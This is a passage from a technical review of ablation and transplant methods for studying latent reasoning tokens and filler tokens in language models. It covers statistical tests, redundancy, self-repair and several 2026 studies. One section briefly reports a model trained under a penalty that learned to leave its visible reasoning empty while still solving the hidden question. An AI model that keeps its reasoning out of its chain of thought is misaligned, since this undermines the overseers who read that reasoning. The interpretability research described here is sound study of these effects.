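A February 2026 study of Coconut and CODI by Li and colleagues is among the most systematic uses of position ablation on latent reasoning. They zeroed the six latent steps one at a time in versions built on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tested these versions on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA.

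Flip rates depended on which step was zeroed, and in several models they peaked in the middle of the sequence. They were higher on GSM8K than on CommonsenseQA. Coconut generally had higher flip rates than CODI on the same underlying model. Stronger models had much lower flip rates, though these still varied from step to step. The paper gives the rates for individual steps only as plotted curves.

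An appendix compares zeros with five other replacements:

- the mean over all latent steps
- the mean for the particular step
- the original activation with noise added
- the overall mean with noise added
- the step's own mean with noise added

In the two examples shown, both from CODI on the Llama model, the steps most sensitive to one replacement tended to be the most sensitive to the others. This supports the claim that some steps matter more than others. However, the size of a flip rate depends on the replacement, and weaker replacements usually gave lower rates. None of the six replacements was a latent step copied from another problem.

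Flip rates alone can't establish which steps are necessary for correctness, although Li and colleagues present the experiment as a test of this. If 20% of answers flip, accuracy could fall by 20 points, stay the same, or even rise. A flip from one wrong answer to another doesn't change accuracy, and wrong answers can be common even without an ablation. Aswal and colleagues' GPT-2 version of Coconut, for example, got nearly two thirds of GSM8K wrong.

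This also weakens the comparison between tasks. Li and colleagues infer that arithmetic relies more on latent computation than commonsense questions do. They may be right, but a wrong arithmetic answer can change to any other number, whereas the commonsense quiz offers only a handful of options. The lower flip rates of stronger models are also ambiguous, because those models may have larger margins between their first and second choices, so the same disturbance changes fewer answers. Without matched controls, some flips may result from general damage caused by the zeros, which Li and colleagues acknowledge can push a model into unfamiliar states.

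A finer measure tracks how a disturbance spreads between steps. Step t is edited, the answer is read out at a later step s with teacher forcing, and the effect is measured as the KL divergence from the clean run, averaged over the tokens of the correct answer. In models that write out their reasoning, the largest effects were mostly on the next step. In latent reasoning, they often skipped steps, and in Coconut they frequently went from an early step straight to the last. KL divergence measures only how much the output distribution changed, so these results don't show whether one step's influence on another helps.

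The experimenter already has both answers to every problem, so splitting the flips by correctness would have resolved much of this with no new data.

### A paired test

In this invented example, an experimenter ablates the last ten dots on 200 problems. Accuracy falls from 70% to 64%.

| | Right after ablation | Wrong after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the clean run | 120 | 20 |
| Wrong in the clean run | 8 | 52 |

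The size of the measured change depends on what the experimenter counts. Of the 200 answers, 20 go from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 12 problems, or 6 points. Correctness changes on 28 problems, or 14%. If 22 of the 52 problems that stayed wrong also got a new wrong answer, the flip rate, which counts every changed answer, would be 50 out of 200, or 25%.

McNemar's test asks whether the loss could be chance. It ignores the 172 problems whose correctness didn't change. If the ablation made no difference to accuracy overall, each of the other 28 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like 28 tosses of a fair coin. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of eight or fewer heads:

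p = 2 × [C(28, 0) + C(28, 1) + … + C(28, 8)] / 2²⁸ = 0.036

Here C(28, k) is the number of ways to choose k problems from 28. An ordinary test that treated 70% and 64% as scores from two separate groups of 200 problems would give p ≈ 0.20. It would miss the effect because most of the uncertainty in each score comes from which problems are in the set, and both runs use the same problems.

When two scores come from the same problems, overlapping error bars don't rule out a real difference. When Aswal and colleagues removed the latent tokens from a Llama version of their mixed-curriculum Coconut model, its arithmetic score fell from 51.7% ± 2.6 to 49.4% ± 2.7, a net loss of about 30 of 1,319 problems. If 100 problems had changed correctness, that loss would be strong evidence of a real difference (p ≈ 0.004), but with 400 changes it would be unremarkable (p ≈ 0.15). Readers can't work out the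 number of changes from the two scores alone, so Aswal and colleagues used the exact McNemar test for paired comparisons.

A significant result here means only that the ablation changed accuracy. To test whether the effect is specific to the ablated positions, the experimenter can build the same table with the control ablation in place of the clean run, ideally repeating this for many matched control draws.

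### What a null result can rule out

With b problems going from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, out of n, an approximate 95% interval for the accuracy drop is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the 200 problems this gives 6 ± 5.1 points, so the true drop could be anywhere from about 1 point to 11.

Suppose an ablation on 100 problems turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. The measured drop is zero, and the 95% interval is ±1.96 × √10 / 100, or about ±6 points. This result is compatible with both no effect and a 5-point loss, so it doesn't show that the positions don't matter. If answers kept changing at the same rate, narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 960 problems. In the chess study, removing the latent tokens had no significant effect on 100 boards but had a small, significant effect on 1,000.

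If correctness changes on none of 100 problems, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though up to about 3% of problems of this kind could change correctness without any appearing in the sample. McNemar's test has little power when there are few changes. If five answers change and all five go from right to wrong, p is 0.0625, so the test needs at least six changes to reach the 5% threshold.

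It helps to decide beforehand the largest drop in accuracy that would be unimportant. If that is 3 points, a null result is informative only when the whole confidence interval lies within 3 points of zero. Graded measures such as logit difference can help when problems are scarce, because every problem contributes some information even if its answer stays the same. *A Implies B* used 60 samples for most of its patching experiments and measured the effects in logit difference. Sixty samples would be far too few to detect a small change in accuracy.

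### Noise between identical runs

Two clean runs may give different results even if the model doesn't sample its words at random. Kshirsagar always took the most likely token and processed one board at a time, but the chess model's score still differed by 3 points between two evaluations. He attributes the difference to the order in which the software did low-precision arithmetic.

The experimenter should therefore run the clean condition twice and report the flip rate between the two runs. If 4% of answers change without any ablation, an ablation that flips 5% shows very little. If a study keeps only the problems that the model solved in the first clean run, all of this instability will look like damage from the ablation.

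Running each problem many times reduces this noise but doesn't increase the number of problems. *MEMENTO* runs each competition question 64 times, but this is still a test of 30 questions. The unit of analysis should therefore be the average change on each problem. To get an interval, the experimenter can resample whole problems at random many times and see how much the overall average varies. Aswal and colleagues used 1,000 such resamples. This interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of problems but not from randomness in training, so a study of one trained model doesn't show whether a second model trained the same way would behave similarly.

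### Testing many positions

The worked example's p-value of 0.036 would be weaker evidence if the experimenter had tested six latent steps and reported the best. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Six tests lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0083, so the result would no longer be significant. Testing a hundred dots separately lowers it to 0.0005, and even if every change were for the worse, at least twelve answers would have to change to reach significance.

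Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and is never stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If three of the six steps have p-values of 0.004, 0.009 and 0.03 and the rest have larger ones, only the first step is significant under Bonferroni, while the first two are significant under Holm.

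Different interventions on the same positions also count as multiple tests. When Kshirsagar filled the latent positions with padding, legal moves fell significantly before reinforcement learning (p = 0.023) but not after it (p = 0.27). With five interventions the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, so the first result is not significant after correction. The two p-values also don't show that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to padding, because that requires a direct comparison. Kshirsagar made one and found that under padding the model kept 81% of its clean score before reinforcement learning and 91% after it, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −5 to 26 points, which includes zero.

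Even with a corrected threshold, the largest measured drop tends to overstate the effect. Suppose that none of the hundred dots matters, but that ablating any one of them flips 28 of 200 answers between right and wrong, with each flip equally likely in either direction. Each measured drop then has a standard error of √28 / 200, or 2.6 percentage points. If the hundred results were independent, the largest would typically be about two and a half standard errors, or 6.6 points. That is bigger than the drop in the worked example, and it comes entirely from selecting the largest of a hundred chance results.

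Testing the chosen position on new problems removes this bias. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory experiments, which search for the parts that matter, from confirmatory ones, which check a specific hypothesis. They recommend graded measures for exploring and consider accuracy a reasonable choice for confirming. With 400 problems, an experimenter might use logit difference on one half to choose the dots, then report McNemar's test on the other half. A single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, although halving the data makes the interval about 40% wider. If the experimenter adds problems because the first result was disappointing, and then tests old and new together, some of the bias returns.

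## What it means when accuracy does not fall

Suppose an experimenter overwrites all hundred dots in the Mozart prompt, accuracy stays the same, and the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude any drop that matters. The dots may have done nothing, but other explanations fit the same result.

| Explanation | What it would mean for the dots | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The positions are unused | The model takes nothing useful from the dots | Ruling out the other rows |
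| The information is also elsewhere | The model also stores the 35 at the word "died" | Ablating both places together |
| The network compensates | Later layers do more of the work once the 35 is missing | Comparing later layers in the clean and ablated runs |
| The task has a shortcut | The model can often guess the sum from surface features of the question | New problems on which the shortcut fails |
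| The test is too weak | The edit left the 35 readable, or there were too few problems | A positive control and more data |

More than one of these can be true at once.

### When either of two positions is enough

Suppose the model stores the 35 at two positions, A and B, and gets the sum right whenever it can read at least one of them.

| Accuracy | B intact | B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A intact | 100% | 100% |
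| A ablated | 100% | 0% |

Ablating A costs nothing and ablating B costs nothing, but ablating both destroys the answer. An experimenter who tests one position at a time would report that neither matters. The interaction between the two positions measures what the single tests miss:

interaction = drop from ablating both − drop from ablating A − drop from ablating B

The interaction is the accuracy drop from ablating both positions together minus the drops from ablating each one alone. Here it is 100 − 0 − 0 = 100 points. If the answer needed both positions, all three drops would be 100 points and the interaction would be 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 points.

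Real cases are likely to be mixed. Suppose both positions hold the 35 on half of the problems, only A does on 30%, and only B does on 20%. Ablating A then costs 30 points, ablating B costs 20, and ablating both costs 100. The interaction is 50 points, which is the share of problems with two copies. (General damage can also produce a positive interaction, so the joint ablation needs joint controls.)

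Masking one of two copies can have no effect even when the model normally uses both. If an attention head gives A and B half of its attention each and reads the same vector v from both, its output is 0.5v + 0.5v = v. Masking A raises B's share to 100%, so the output is still v, even though A supplied half of it in the clean run. Setting A's value to zero would leave only 0.5v, so whether the experimenter sees an effect here depends on the method of ablation.

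Testing every pair among a hundred dots would take 4,950 ablations, and testing larger groups would take far more. It's better to ablate all the dots first. If accuracy falls, the experimenter can leave one dot intact at a time and ablate the other 99. In the toy model, accuracy stays at 100% only when the intact dot is A or B. If accuracy doesn't fall when all the dots are ablated, there may still be a copy outside the dots, which the experimenter can't find by ablating only dots.

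### Positions that only work together

In the toy model, restoring A alone would recover the answer. Some models have more spread-out redundancy, in which no single position is either necessary or sufficient. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) found this in in-context learning, where a model infers its task from a few worked examples in the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, probes identified the task from single positions with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activation at a single position never made the model switch to another task, at any of its 28 layers. Replacing the activations at all the examples' output tokens together, at layer 8, made it switch in up to 96% of 50 trials.

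Disrupting any one example's position had no effect on the task either, whereas disrupting the final query's position interfered in 53% to 100% of cases. A majority vote among the examples would produce this pattern, because if five examples signal the same task, changing one leaves four that still signal it. The study concerns examples in a prompt, so it doesn't show that reasoning steps work this way. But it does show that single-position tests of necessity and sufficiency can both give zero for a set of positions with a very large joint effect.

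### Compensation after the ablation

The network may also compensate for the ablation. McGrath and colleagues described this form of self-repair in 2023 and called it the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Aswal and colleagues cite that work as a reason not to treat a null result as proof that latent tokens had no influence while they were present.

Self-repair can happen without a dedicated backup mechanism. In the attention example, one cause is the softmax, which redistributes a masked position's share among the remaining positions. Normalisation is another. Suppose A and B each add 3 units to the answer position's vector in the direction that favours "128", and everything else adds 4 units at right angles to it. The vector's length is √(6² + 4²) = 7.2, so after the model rescales it to length 1, the part that favours "128" is 6 / 7.2 = 0.83. Without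 A's contribution, the length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the part that favours "128" is 3 / 5 = 0.60. Removing A therefore halves the evidence for "128" but reduces the signal to the next layer by only 28%.

The experimenter can look for compensation by measuring how much each later component adds to the logit of the right answer, with and without the ablation. A component that adds more after the ablation is compensating. An experimenter who looks only at accuracy can't distinguish compensation from a second copy of the information that the model was already using.

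### Removing every latent token

Aswal and colleagues avoided the problem of single ablations by removing all the latent tokens at test time on 500 graph questions and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Their placeholder control isolates the contribution of Coconut's feedback. In a second control, they kept the feedback but drew 30% of the training steps from other stages of the curriculum, which isolates the effect of training order.

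| Accuracy with latent tokens → without | Graph task, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| Placeholder control | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
| Mixed-curriculum control | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% | 44.6% → 23.5% |

On the graph task, removing the latent tokens significantly reduced accuracy only in the mixed-curriculum GPT-2 model (p = 0.002). In the four Llama models, removal didn't change the correctness of any graph question. On arithmetic, accuracy fell sharply in most models. The same architecture can therefore depend on its latent tokens for one task but not for another.

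The mixed-curriculum GPT-2 model improved at arithmetic when its latent tokens were removed. It solved 184 problems it had previously missed and missed 74 it had previously solved, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary Coconut model tended to jump straight to an answer when given fewer latent steps than usual. When they mixed data from earlier stages into the later stages of training, the model instead wrote out the missing steps in words. The mixed-curriculum GPT-2 model probably does the same, since its 39.1% accuracy without latent tokens is close to the 41.9% that Aswal and colleagues measured for a GPT-2 model trained to write out its steps. If so, it compensated for the removal by switching to a different way of reasoning. Allowing the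 model to output only an answer would test this.

A second experiment shows that the model does depend on those latent tokens when they are present. When Aswal and colleagues removed from them only the directions to which the loss was most sensitive, the mixed-curriculum model's arithmetic score fell from 30.8% to 9.9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 28.9%. The answer was therefore passing through the latent tokens, although the model's score of 39.1% without them would, on its own, have suggested that they were useless or harmful.

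### Restoring one latent token or all of them

In causal tracing, the opposite test, Aswal and colleagues copied clean activations into a run on a different problem and measured how far the output moved back towards the clean one:

recovery = 1 − KL after copying / KL before copying

A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. The average divergences in their tables give these figures for the GPT-2 models on arithmetic:

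| Recovery of the clean output | Best single latent token | All latent tokens | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 40% | 69% | 52% |
| Placeholder control | 15% | 43% | 54% |
| Mixed-curriculum control | 36% | 64% | 50% |
| CODI | 23% | 48% | 60% |

In Coconut, restoring all the latent tokens recovered more of the original output than restoring the entire prompt. The recoveries from restoring each of the six tokens singly add up to about 180%, far more than the 69% from restoring them together, so the tokens carry overlapping information. Overlap has the opposite effect on ablation, where the single effects add up to less than the joint effect. Some of the overlap is probably due to the feedback loop, because restoring an early latent token also changes the ones computed from it.

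On the graph task, restoring the prompt recovered about 90% of Coconut's output, while restoring the latent tokens recovered about 7%, which the paper treats as no recovery. The arithmetic result was also weaker in the Llama version of Coconut, where restoring all the latent tokens recovered only about 20%, although removing them had lowered accuracy by 21 points.

### Is influence a matter of degree?

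Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is graded and argue against sorting latent tokens into "used" and "bypassed". The arithmetic results support this view well. Recovery ranges from 15% to 69% depending on the model and the number of positions, with no natural cut-off between the two categories.

Their case on the graph task rests mainly on amplification. Removing the loss-sensitive directions left Coconut's accuracy at 98.0%, so they multiplied the component in those directions instead. At 10 times its normal size, 0.2% of answers changed. At 100 times, 34.4% changed, compared with 1.2% for random directions. The placeholder control reached 49.4%, but in CODI only 1.2% of answers changed, about the same as for random directions.

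The difference between 34.4% and 1.2% shows that later layers can read those directions, but it's weak evidence that the directions affect answers at their normal size. In Coconut the component makes up only 2.6% of the vector's length, so multiplying it by 100 makes it 2.6 times as long as the whole original vector, a state the model never encounters in normal use. If any measurable influence counted as use, hardly any position in a transformer would be unused. For the graph task, it seems fairer to say that the latent tokens had little or no effect on the answers, though the model could still respond to them.

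Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that their edits can push a model into unfamiliar states, and that they studied small models with six latent steps, trained separately for each task.

### One harmless replacement

A study of models that reason about images makes nearly the opposite argument. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four vision-language models that produce latent tokens as a kind of imagined picture. During training, a loss term pulls these tokens towards an encoding of a helper image, usually a crop of the part of the picture that matters. The researchers replaced the latent tokens with zeros, noise or the encoding of a crop from an unrelated image, or skipped them altogether. They also tried "oracle" latent tokens, computed from the correct helper image. These are the accuracies on VisCoT, a set of questions about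 images, for the models' supervised versions where there was a choice:

| | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own latent tokens | 62% | 73% | 78% | 76% |
| Unrelated image | 64% | 73% | 78% | 75% |
| Noise | 61% | 74% | 80% | 71% |
| Zeros | 59% | 76% | 79% | 41% |
| Skipped | 60% | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| Oracle | 63% | 77% | 79% | 77% |

Viveiros and colleagues argue that if even one replacement containing no information about the right answer leaves accuracy unchanged, the model doesn't need its own latent tokens to reach that accuracy. Replacing Monet's latent tokens with zeros cut its accuracy by 35 points, but they argue that this doesn't matter, because the replacements that lower accuracy may simply do general damage. Li and Janson's argument for trusting the least harmful total ablation leads to the same conclusion.

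The argument is sound, but only skipping a latent token tests the whole position, because a replaced token still leaves a position where the model can read the picture, as in the chess study. On VisCoT, skipping does not lower accuracy for LVR, LanteRn or Monet. ILVR loses about 2 points there, and on V\* Bench, a test of fine visual detail, it falls from 63% to 46%. Skipping also lowers the accuracy of Monet's supervised version on another benchmark, GQA, from 70% to 33%, while using tokens from an unrelated image leaves it at 70%. In that case the model needs some normal latent token, but it doesn't have to come from the picture in question.

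The conclusion also depends on statistical power. Viveiros and colleagues count a model as relying on its latent tokens only if it scores significantly higher with them than with every one of four replacements. None of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark met that standard. But V\* Bench has only 191 questions and their BLINK subset has 265, so one of the four replacements could easily match the clean score by luck. The VisCoT results are much better evidence because they cover 3,000 questions.

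The third problem is that the paper infers "little to no causal effect" on the answer from the finding that the latent tokens are not needed for accuracy. Skipping LVR's latent tokens raised its VisCoT score by about 5 points, or some 150 questions, which is too many for chance, so those tokens do affect the answers, for the worse. This distinction largely resolves the disagreement with Aswal and colleagues, because one study tests whether accuracy requires the latent tokens and the other tests whether the tokens influence the output.

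### Attention to empty positions

Viveiros and colleagues also measured attention to the latent tokens from the text written after them. Zeroing the latent tokens increased this attention in all three models they checked.

| Share of attention on latent positions | LanteRn | LVR | Monet (after reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text, own latent tokens | 0.46% | 4.02% | 1.92% |
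| Reasoning text, zeros | 2.23% | 5.20% | 7.08% |
| Answer, own latent tokens | 0.24% | 1.84% | 1.14% |
| Answer, zeros | 1.43% | 2.84% | 1.58% |

In LanteRn, attention from the reasoning text rose almost fivefold while VisCoT accuracy stayed within a point of its original value. A position can therefore receive attention without contributing anything useful. Low attention also doesn't explain why these ablations had no effect on accuracy.

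### Empty content or an unread position

Ablating a position may leave accuracy unchanged because the model doesn't read that position, or because the model reads it but it contains nothing helpful. Ablating a model's own latent tokens can't distinguish these explanations. Viveiros and colleagues did so by training LanteRn on puzzles in which one Tetris-like shape has been rotated and the model must apply the same rotation to another shape. The helper image shows the second shape after rotation, which the model can't crop from the original picture.

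Accuracy was 86% with oracle latent tokens and 25% to 30% with zeros, noise or an unrelated helper image, while guessing gives 25%. So this model's answers depend on what the positions contain. But with its own latent tokens it scored only 33%, because it couldn't produce good ones. Ablating only those tokens would have lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points, which would not have shown how strong the dependence can be.

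For the original LanteRn, even oracle tokens brought almost no gain, probably because a crop adds little to a picture the model can already see. When the researchers retrained the model on pictures with the relevant region blacked out, accuracy was 75% with oracle tokens and 59% to 61% with the replacements. This result is also a positive control, showing that these replacements can lower accuracy when a model needs its latent tokens.

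### Noise and shortcuts

Cui and colleagues attribute null results on the graph task to shortcuts, in which the model maps the question directly to an answer without going through the latent steps. They compared Coconut and CODI, whose training constrains the latent tokens only indirectly, with two methods that supervise those tokens closely. SIM-CoT trains each latent token so that a decoder can recover the matching written step from it, and CoLaR trains latent tokens to match averages of the written tokens. After the latent steps, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 100 in every dimension to the latent embedding. In the Llama models, the noise was about a hundred times as long as the latent vector.

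| Llama 1B, clean → with noise | Arithmetic | Graph task |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% → 20.6% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% → 27.5% | 100% → 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% → 10.1% | 100% → 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% → 3.3% | 98.2% → 60.9% |
| Written steps | 61.7% → 0.03% | 90.6% → 0.4% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that weaker supervision encourages shortcuts. The arithmetic results fit this, but on the graph task, ablation lowers SIM-CoT's accuracy only slightly more than that of the weakly supervised methods, so close supervision doesn't always make the model depend on its latent tokens.

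The comparison with written steps is less informative than it looks. The graph task has two possible answers, so a model that has lost all its information should still get about half the questions right. A score of 0.4% suggests that the noise stopped the model from producing a usable answer at all. CoLaR's 60.9% is easier to interpret, because losing the relevant information would make accuracy fall towards 50%.

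It's also unclear how much of the latent reasoning the noise destroyed. The paper describes adding it to the embedding of "the latent token" after the latent steps end. If only the last token changed, the model could still use the earlier ones to answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* found the intermediate result in the early latent positions and no transfer from the last. Cui and colleagues also cut the number of latent steps to zero, which avoids this ambiguity, and most methods still kept almost all of their accuracy on the graph task.

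Even so, these tests do not establish that the model uses a shortcut. A GPT-2 or Llama model has many layers in which to follow links at the prompt positions, so it may still reason in several steps without latent tokens. It may instead rely on surface cues. Distinguishing the two would require problems on which the cues point to the wrong answer.

Whether accuracy falls can also depend on how the model was trained, even on the same task. Cui and colleagues modified Coconut's training on the graph task by reusing data from earlier stages and, early on, supervising only the next step instead of the whole remaining solution. With both changes, the GPT-2 model scored 93.6% normally and 4.4% under noise. With either change alone, it stayed above 93% under noise. But 4.4% is again far below what guessing would score, so general damage must account for part of that drop. The paper also gives two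 different scores for the unmodified GPT-2 Coconut under noise, 89.0% in one table and 97.8% in another.

### Stable accuracy, changed answers

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* swapped latent tokens between questions in four Coconut-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| | Accuracy before swap | Accuracy after swap | Answers changed |
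|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.7% | 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3% | 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4% | 71.0% | 23.1% |

Llama 3's accuracy hardly changed, although more than one in six of its answers were different. The latent tokens therefore seem to influence answers without making them more accurate, unless much of this change would also appear between two identical runs. The paper concludes that the tokens provide "at most a weak directional bias", which fits these figures better than its description of the tokens as placeholders.

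Swapping written reasoning changed far more answers, between 53% and 75%. That comparison is biased towards the paper's conclusion, because a written solution to another question may state the wrong answer outright. The models had also learned to use latent tokens on a logic task, while MMLU mostly tests knowledge, a limitation that Viveiros and colleagues raise too. A model that doesn't need latent tokens to recall a fact might still need them to follow an argument.

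*Do Latent Tokens Think?* tested for shortcuts directly by training models on biased data, such as multiple-choice questions whose correct answers cluster on certain options. It reports that Coconut models consistently exploited such patterns. A claim about shortcuts needs this kind of evidence, which ablation can't provide.

### Which conclusions survive

If the edit worked and the interval is narrow, a null result shows that the model can reach the same accuracy on these problems without what the ablation removed. One replacement that doesn't lower accuracy is enough to show this, if the experimenter tests it on enough problems. The conclusion covers only the ablated position after a single-position ablation, but the whole set after a joint ablation or removal. This is sufficient evidence for someone who wants to skip the latent tokens to save computation.

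Determining how the model reached its answers when the positions were present requires more evidence. It is reasonable to say the positions had little influence if the flip rate is no higher than between two clean runs and restoring the positions in a run on another problem recovers nothing. Coconut comes close to meeting that standard on the graph task, but the mixed-curriculum model does not on arithmetic, even though removing the positions improved its score.

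### Why removal can't show what training needed

Removing latent tokens at test time does not change the weights the model learned with them. On the graph task, Coconut without its latent tokens still did far better than the GPT-2 model, with a score of 79.0%, that Aswal and colleagues trained to write out its steps. Something in Coconut's training evidently helped even when the latent tokens were removed.

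The placeholder control suggests that the feedback wasn't essential, but the placeholder model also had extra positions throughout training. Both models learned from a curriculum that removed the written steps in stages, and the curriculum alone may explain the benefit. Testing this would require training a model on the same stages with nothing in place of the missing steps. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* describes a method of this kind from 2024, in which Deng and colleagues progressively removed written reasoning during training.

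Viveiros and colleagues trained a version of LanteRn on the same questions with placeholder tokens that carried no information about the helper image. It reached 79% accuracy, the same as the version trained and tested with oracle tokens. On the rotation puzzles, the placeholder version reached 34%, against 86% with oracle tokens. So for ordinary crops, the content of the latent tokens wasn't needed in training either, though we can't tell from this comparison whether the extra positions themselves helped.

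The drop after removal can also be a poor measure of how much the latent tokens added in training. Coconut's arithmetic score fell to 7.7% without them, but Shen and colleagues got 19.1% from a GPT-2 model trained to answer directly. The two studies' training details differ, but the gap suggests that Coconut scored low partly because it had learned to answer with latent tokens and never without them.

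## What it means when accuracy falls

Now suppose that overwriting the dots does lower accuracy, and by more than matched controls do. The answer then depends on something at those positions, but the drop doesn't reveal what. In the Mozart prompt, it could be any of these:

| What the dots contributed | Why the answer goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| An intermediate result | The model retrieved 35 at the dots, and now has nothing to add to 93 |
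| A copy of the question | The dots held Mozart's name, which later layers need to look up his age |
| A relay | The model retrieved 35 at the word "died", and the dots only passed it on |
| A formatting cue | The dots signalled that a bare number comes next |

Only in the first case does the model do part of the problem's work at the dots.

### Positions that only act as a cue

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) describe a clear example of a cue. They trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weights model, to answer two questions in one response, and penalised it for discussing the second question in its reasoning about the first. The model learned to write an empty first passage of reasoning and got the second question right 96.5% of the time. Deleting that passage lowered accuracy to 94.4%, a small drop but well outside the margins of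 error. Replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy in full, so accuracy depended on something being there, whatever its content.

Filler tokens can also improve accuracy without holding any information about the problem. On four-digit multiplication with no worked examples in the prompt, fillers still improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy when a mask stopped them from attending to any earlier text, so the model couldn't have computed anything about the two numbers at those positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the fillers may redistribute attention or that the change in position may itself help. Fillers can lower accuracy for similar reasons. Lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to almost zero, and the model wrote long outputs instead of short answers.

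Mean ablation and resampling should leave a cue intact, because the cue is the same in every problem. If accuracy still falls under both, the ablated positions could have held an intermediate result, a copy of the question or a relayed value.

### Predicting a particular wrong answer

A transplant from one problem (the donor) into a run on another (the target) narrows the possible explanations. If Beethoven's question is the donor and Mozart's is the target, general damage might produce 127, 135 or no number at all, but there is no reason to expect it to produce Beethoven's 149.

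This protection is weaker when the model is more likely to give the donor's answer by chance. On a quiz with four options, a model that guesses at random will match the donor's answer a quarter of the time. This makes MMLU, where *Do Latent Tokens Think?* exchanged latent tokens between random questions, a poor setting for this test. Accidental matches are much rarer when the answer can be any of several hundred numbers.

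*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) sets out a careful design for models that reason about images with eight latent tokens. The target's image and question stay fixed while latent tokens from a donor image replace the target's own. A sham swap writes the target's own tokens back, and a swap from an unrelated image measures how much any foreign content disturbs the model. The main measure is

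donor effect = share of donor answers after the swap − share after the sham

The design also replaces one, two or four tokens at a time and compares the chosen positions with random ones.

A transplant can only reveal the role of something that differs between the two runs. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B count the variables in short pieces of code, and animal names helped more as fillers than Fibonacci numbers. Copying activations from the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90% of the accuracy gap in layers 0 to 30, but copying a single position wasn't enough. Because this transplant changed the type of filler, it tests why some fillers work better than others, not whether they hold an intermediate result. High recovery in the earliest layers is also unsurprising, because copying every filler position there is nearly the same as replacing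 the filler words.

### A donor that differs in two values

If the donor question also asks the model to add 93, an answer of 149 has two explanations. The dots may hold Beethoven's age, 56, to which the model then adds 93, or they may already hold the finished sum. A donor with a different number to add separates them. Suppose the donor asks for Beethoven's age at death plus 20, which is 76:

| What the model takes from the donor's dots | Expected answer |
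|---|---|
| The age at death, or the person's name | 56 + 93 = 149 |
| The finished sum | 76 |
| The number to add | 35 + 20 = 55 |
| Nothing specific to the problem | 128 |
| Activations that disrupt the calculation | No particular number |

The first row still combines an intermediate result with a copy of part of the question. To separate those, the experimenter could take the dots from the prompt "What is 56 plus 93?", which contains no name. If they also move the answer to 149, the model can use a number stored at the dots. (If they don't, the reason may just be that the two prompts are too different.)

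### Transplanting dots in DeepSeek V3

Brauer and colleagues transplanted dots between questions to find out what they contribute. They began by measuring how much filler tokens improve accuracy in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, an open-weights model with a trillion parameters:

| Accuracy without filler → with filler | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
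| A letter in the name of a city or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

One problem in the equations task is "ab=51; da=2ab-21; what is 3da-79?", with some irrelevant definitions mixed in. Kimi K2 was tested on a slightly easier version. On the one-fact task, accuracy was about 10 points lower with scrambled counting or alphabet sequences than with ordered ones, so a filler's form matters as well as its length.

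Brauer and colleagues ran the transplants only on DeepSeek V3. For the one-fact task, they made 500 pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts. In each pair, they replaced the keys and values at a hundred dots in one question with those from the other, the donor. The donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens and became the model's answer in 13% of pairs.

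For the equations, 409 pairs shared the final question but differed in the intermediate value. In the example above, da is 81 and the answer is 164, but a donor with da = 59 would give 98. The transplant raised the donor's answer from 236th place to 15th. It changed the model's answer in 34.7% of pairs, but the model gave the donor's answer in only 6.4% of all pairs.

Those percentages correspond to about 142 changed answers, 26 of which matched the donor's answer. If the changed answers had been picked at random from as few as fifty plausible numbers, only about three would have matched. General damage therefore doesn't explain the 26, though it may explain many of the other 116. An experiment that counted only changed answers would not have distinguished the 26 from the rest.

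A rise in rank is weaker evidence than a full swap. The token in 11th place may have a tiny probability, and a disturbance that makes the model unsure of the number could raise the rank of many wrong numbers. Transplanting dots from an unrelated problem while tracking the original donor's answer would show how much of the rise is specific to that donor.

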